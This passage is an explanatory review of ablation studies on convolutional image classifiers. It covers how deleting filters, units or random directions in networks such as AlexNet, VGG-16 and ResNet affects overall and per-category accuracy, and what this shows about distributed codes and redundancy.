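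In the ordinary networks, the earliest of the three layers was more vulnerable than the two later ones and had less redundancy in every run. The layers had the same width, so this is a fair comparison of depth, although none of them was the network's first hidden layer.

The readout matters in the 1986 argument too. In a simplified version of their word network, Hinton and colleagues let a meaning unit turn on only if every active middle unit supported it. If u middle units are active, each covers w words, and a given piece of meaning belongs to a fraction p of all words, the chance that it turns on wrongly is

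f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1))^u

For p = 0.1, w = 5 and u = 5, this is about 0.5%. It rises to 1.4% with one active unit missing and 12% with three missing, so performance degrades gracefully. But the calculation assumes that the threshold for turning on a piece of meaning falls with the number of active middle units. If the threshold stayed just below five, losing one active unit would prevent every correct piece of meaning from turning on. AlexNet's biases act as these thresholds, and they stay fixed when an experimenter deletes a filter.

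### The first layer also has a distributed code

An edge in a photograph usually activates several first-layer filters with similar orientations, and each of those filters responds to edges in pictures of almost every category. The first layer therefore spreads information over its units at least as much as the later layers do. The selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues rises with depth, so units near the input are the least specialised by that measure. If spreading information were enough to make a layer robust, the first layer should be the hardest to damage.

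A 1986 theory by Hinton and colleagues gives a reason to expect the first layer to be robust. They showed that units with broad, overlapping ranges can record a feature more precisely than narrowly tuned ones. If n units each respond within a radius r and a feature has k properties, such as orientation and size, the precision is proportional to n × r^(k − 1). For an edge with six properties, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as precise. Because precision is proportional to the number of units, deleting half of them only halves it.

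Deleting half of AlexNet's first-layer filters removed over 95% of its accuracy, far more than this formula would predict. The formula describes what an ideal readout could recover when many units respond to every feature. AlexNet's 96 filters differ in orientation, spacing, colour and which side of an edge is bright, so only a few may respond to any one combination of these.

A layer that has to encode many patterns may also have no spare units. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) analyses networks in which a set of neurons represents each feature, and explains that a fixed number of neurons can reliably represent only a limited number of features. As more features share the same neurons, their codes overlap and errors increase. The analysis uses simple logical features, so it doesn't give a limit for 96 edge and colour filters.

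### What the gap between scattered and whole-filter deletion shows

Cheney and colleagues inferred redundancy because deleting scattered weights did less harm than deleting the same number of weights as whole filters. If every feature in a layer depended on just one feature in the layer before, cutting half the connections at random would disable as many features as deleting half the earlier filters. Since scattered deletion did less harm, they concluded that each feature draws on several earlier ones, and that most of these would be enough if another were missing.

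The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the gap alone does not establish the second. If a unit adds up 100 unrelated cues of equal strength and we delete a random 50 of its weights, the remaining sum still has a correlation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the original, although no cue is a copy of another. If the cues were all copies, the correlation would be 1. Scattered deletion leaves every unit with an approximate version of its feature, while whole-filter deletion removes some features completely. A gap between the two can therefore arise whenever units combine many inputs, even if none of those inputs are copies.

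The first layer shows the same gap, even though its inputs are pixels, so the case for greater redundancy in later layers has to rest on the shapes of the damage curves, in particular on how long accuracy holds up as scattered weights are deleted. Cheney and colleagues also note that accuracy fell measurably almost every time they deleted more scattered weights, so even in the later layers the features are unlikely to be perfect copies of each other.

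### Damage to a single class

A late layer can have few copies and still seem robust if each unit matters to only a few categories. In the scene network of Zhou and colleagues, removing one fifth-layer unit could lower accuracy on a category by about 50%, but removing any single unit from three of the convolutional layers lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls, for instance, greatly reduced accuracy on waterfalls and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. A loss of 50 percentage points in one of 365 equally common categories lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

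They then removed several fifth-layer units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most harmed accuracy on a particular category. Averaged over all the categories, removing five units lowered the chosen category's accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten of the layer's 256 units (about 4%) lowered it by more than 40%. Removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference.

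These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images. Bau, Zhu and colleagues avoided this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) by ranking the units on training images and testing on new ones. They removed units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, of a VGG-16 trained on the same kinds of scene. For each category, they measured how well the network could tell images in that category from all others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

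| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all the categories, removing each category's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that category to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6%.

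The layer's code for ski resorts is spread over about 20 units, and the other 492 contain no substitute that the rest of the network can use. A readout refitted to those 492 units might still find some information about ski resorts, but Bau and colleagues did not test this.

Random deletion rarely exposes this dependence. If we remove 20 of the 512 units at random, we delete on average only about 0.8 of the 20 that matter most for ski resorts (20 × 20/512). Even removing half the layer at random would leave about ten of them.

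*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) gives an example of a network still recognising a class after much heavier losses. The researchers reconstructed an image from each channel (feature map) and ranked the channels by how strongly their reconstructions concentrated on the tail of a Birman cat. When the researchers removed 70% of the channels at random, the network still gave the right class a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.61 when they removed the channels most focused on the tail first. They tested only one class, and a high probability for that class does not show that the network could still recognise the others.

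### Random directions as a control

With 365 categories, the worst-hit one will show a sizeable loss after almost any damage, partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing units with removing random directions. If a is the list of activities in a layer and q is a random direction of length 1, removing that direction gives

a′ = a − (q · a) q

When q points along the axis of a single unit, this simply sets the unit to zero.

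Suppose an image of a bed produces activities of (4, 0) in two units, and an image of a waterfall produces (0, 4). Deleting the first unit reduces the bed's activities to (0, 0) and leaves the waterfall's unchanged. Deleting the diagonal direction (1, 1) instead leaves (2, −2) for the bed and (−2, 2) for the waterfall. Both signals are weaker, but a suitable readout could still tell them apart.

In AlexNet's fifth layer and the last stage of a ResNet-18, removing a unit harmed the worst-hit category more than removing a random direction did. If these layers had spread every category evenly over all their units, the choice of direction should have made little difference. Removing a unit also harmed overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

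### Selective units and important units

These findings seem to conflict with an earlier one by Morcos and colleagues, who found that the units most selective for one category were not the most important. In their digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Almost all of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and selectivity and importance were unrelated in the later layers.

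Both groups can be right because they measured different kinds of damage. In a network with 100 equally common categories, removing a highly selective unit might lower accuracy by 50 percentage points in one category and leave the others unchanged, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points. Removing an unselective unit might lower accuracy by 2 points in every category, and therefore overall. Removing the unselective unit then does four times as much damage to overall accuracy, although removing the selective one does 25 times as much damage to the category it affects most.

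Zhou and colleagues found this pattern within a single network. Removing a more selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected category more. A unit's selectivity for each category also helped to predict which category would lose the most accuracy. A classifier fitted to fifth-layer units from three AlexNets correctly picked that category out of 365 for 38% of the units in two other AlexNets.

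Selectivity does not fully describe what a unit does. *What is Missing?* (2026) reports that channels important for one class often also signal the absence of closely related classes. When the image patches that activated such a channel least were pasted in, they suppressed it, while random patches had little effect. Removing the channel could therefore make two similar classes harder to tell apart, but an index based on average activity would not reveal this role. The evidence is qualitative and comes from examples of individual channels.

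Two units that respond to similar things also can't necessarily replace each other. Bau and colleagues found several units for some concepts, such as airplanes and heads. But *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) points out that zebra stripes and boarfish stripes are similar in meaning, yet a network that has to recognise both animals may use them quite differently.

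### How much averaging explains

Damage confined to one category lowers overall accuracy less when there are more categories. In the small digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, one first-layer unit mattered almost exclusively for recognising the digit 1, and removing it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 percentage points. Losing an entire ImageNet category would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Removing the most damaging unit in the digit classifier lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, so that unit was not specialised.

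Averaging can make a single late unit look dispensable, but the loss of most of a layer still shows in the average. If each category depended on its own few units, with no substitutes, deleting half the layer should ruin roughly half the categories. The nearly straight decline in AlexNet's second to fifth layers is consistent with this, although other codes could produce the same decline. Deleting units from the dense layers did less damage than this pattern predicts, so those layers must have some further protection.

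The VGG-16 that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 could lose 60% of the filters in a late layer without losing accuracy. Spare units are a more likely explanation than averaging accuracy over many categories. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, so losing the ability to recognize even one would have lowered accuracy by ten points.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared layers at different depths in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they estimated how much every channel in selected blocks of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top answer. The deeper the layer, the more these contributions were concentrated in a few channels. So for any one image, a randomly chosen late channel is less likely to matter than an early one.

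Melander and colleagues next looked for groups of channels that contributed together, matched them to categories and deleted the strongest channels in a group. In one example, deleting 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other categories largely unaffected. Deletions became much more selective for a single category between the sixth and seventh blocks. The same approach worked less well in a vision transformer, perhaps because the researchers treated its tokens like positions in a feature map.

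In the blocks before that rise, it was much harder to harm one category without harming others, as we would expect if most categories share the early channels. These blocks come after the first convolutional layer, so the experiment did not test that layer's edge and colour filters. If those filters are shared even more widely, deleting one would affect many categories, and averaging over categories would do little to hide the damage.
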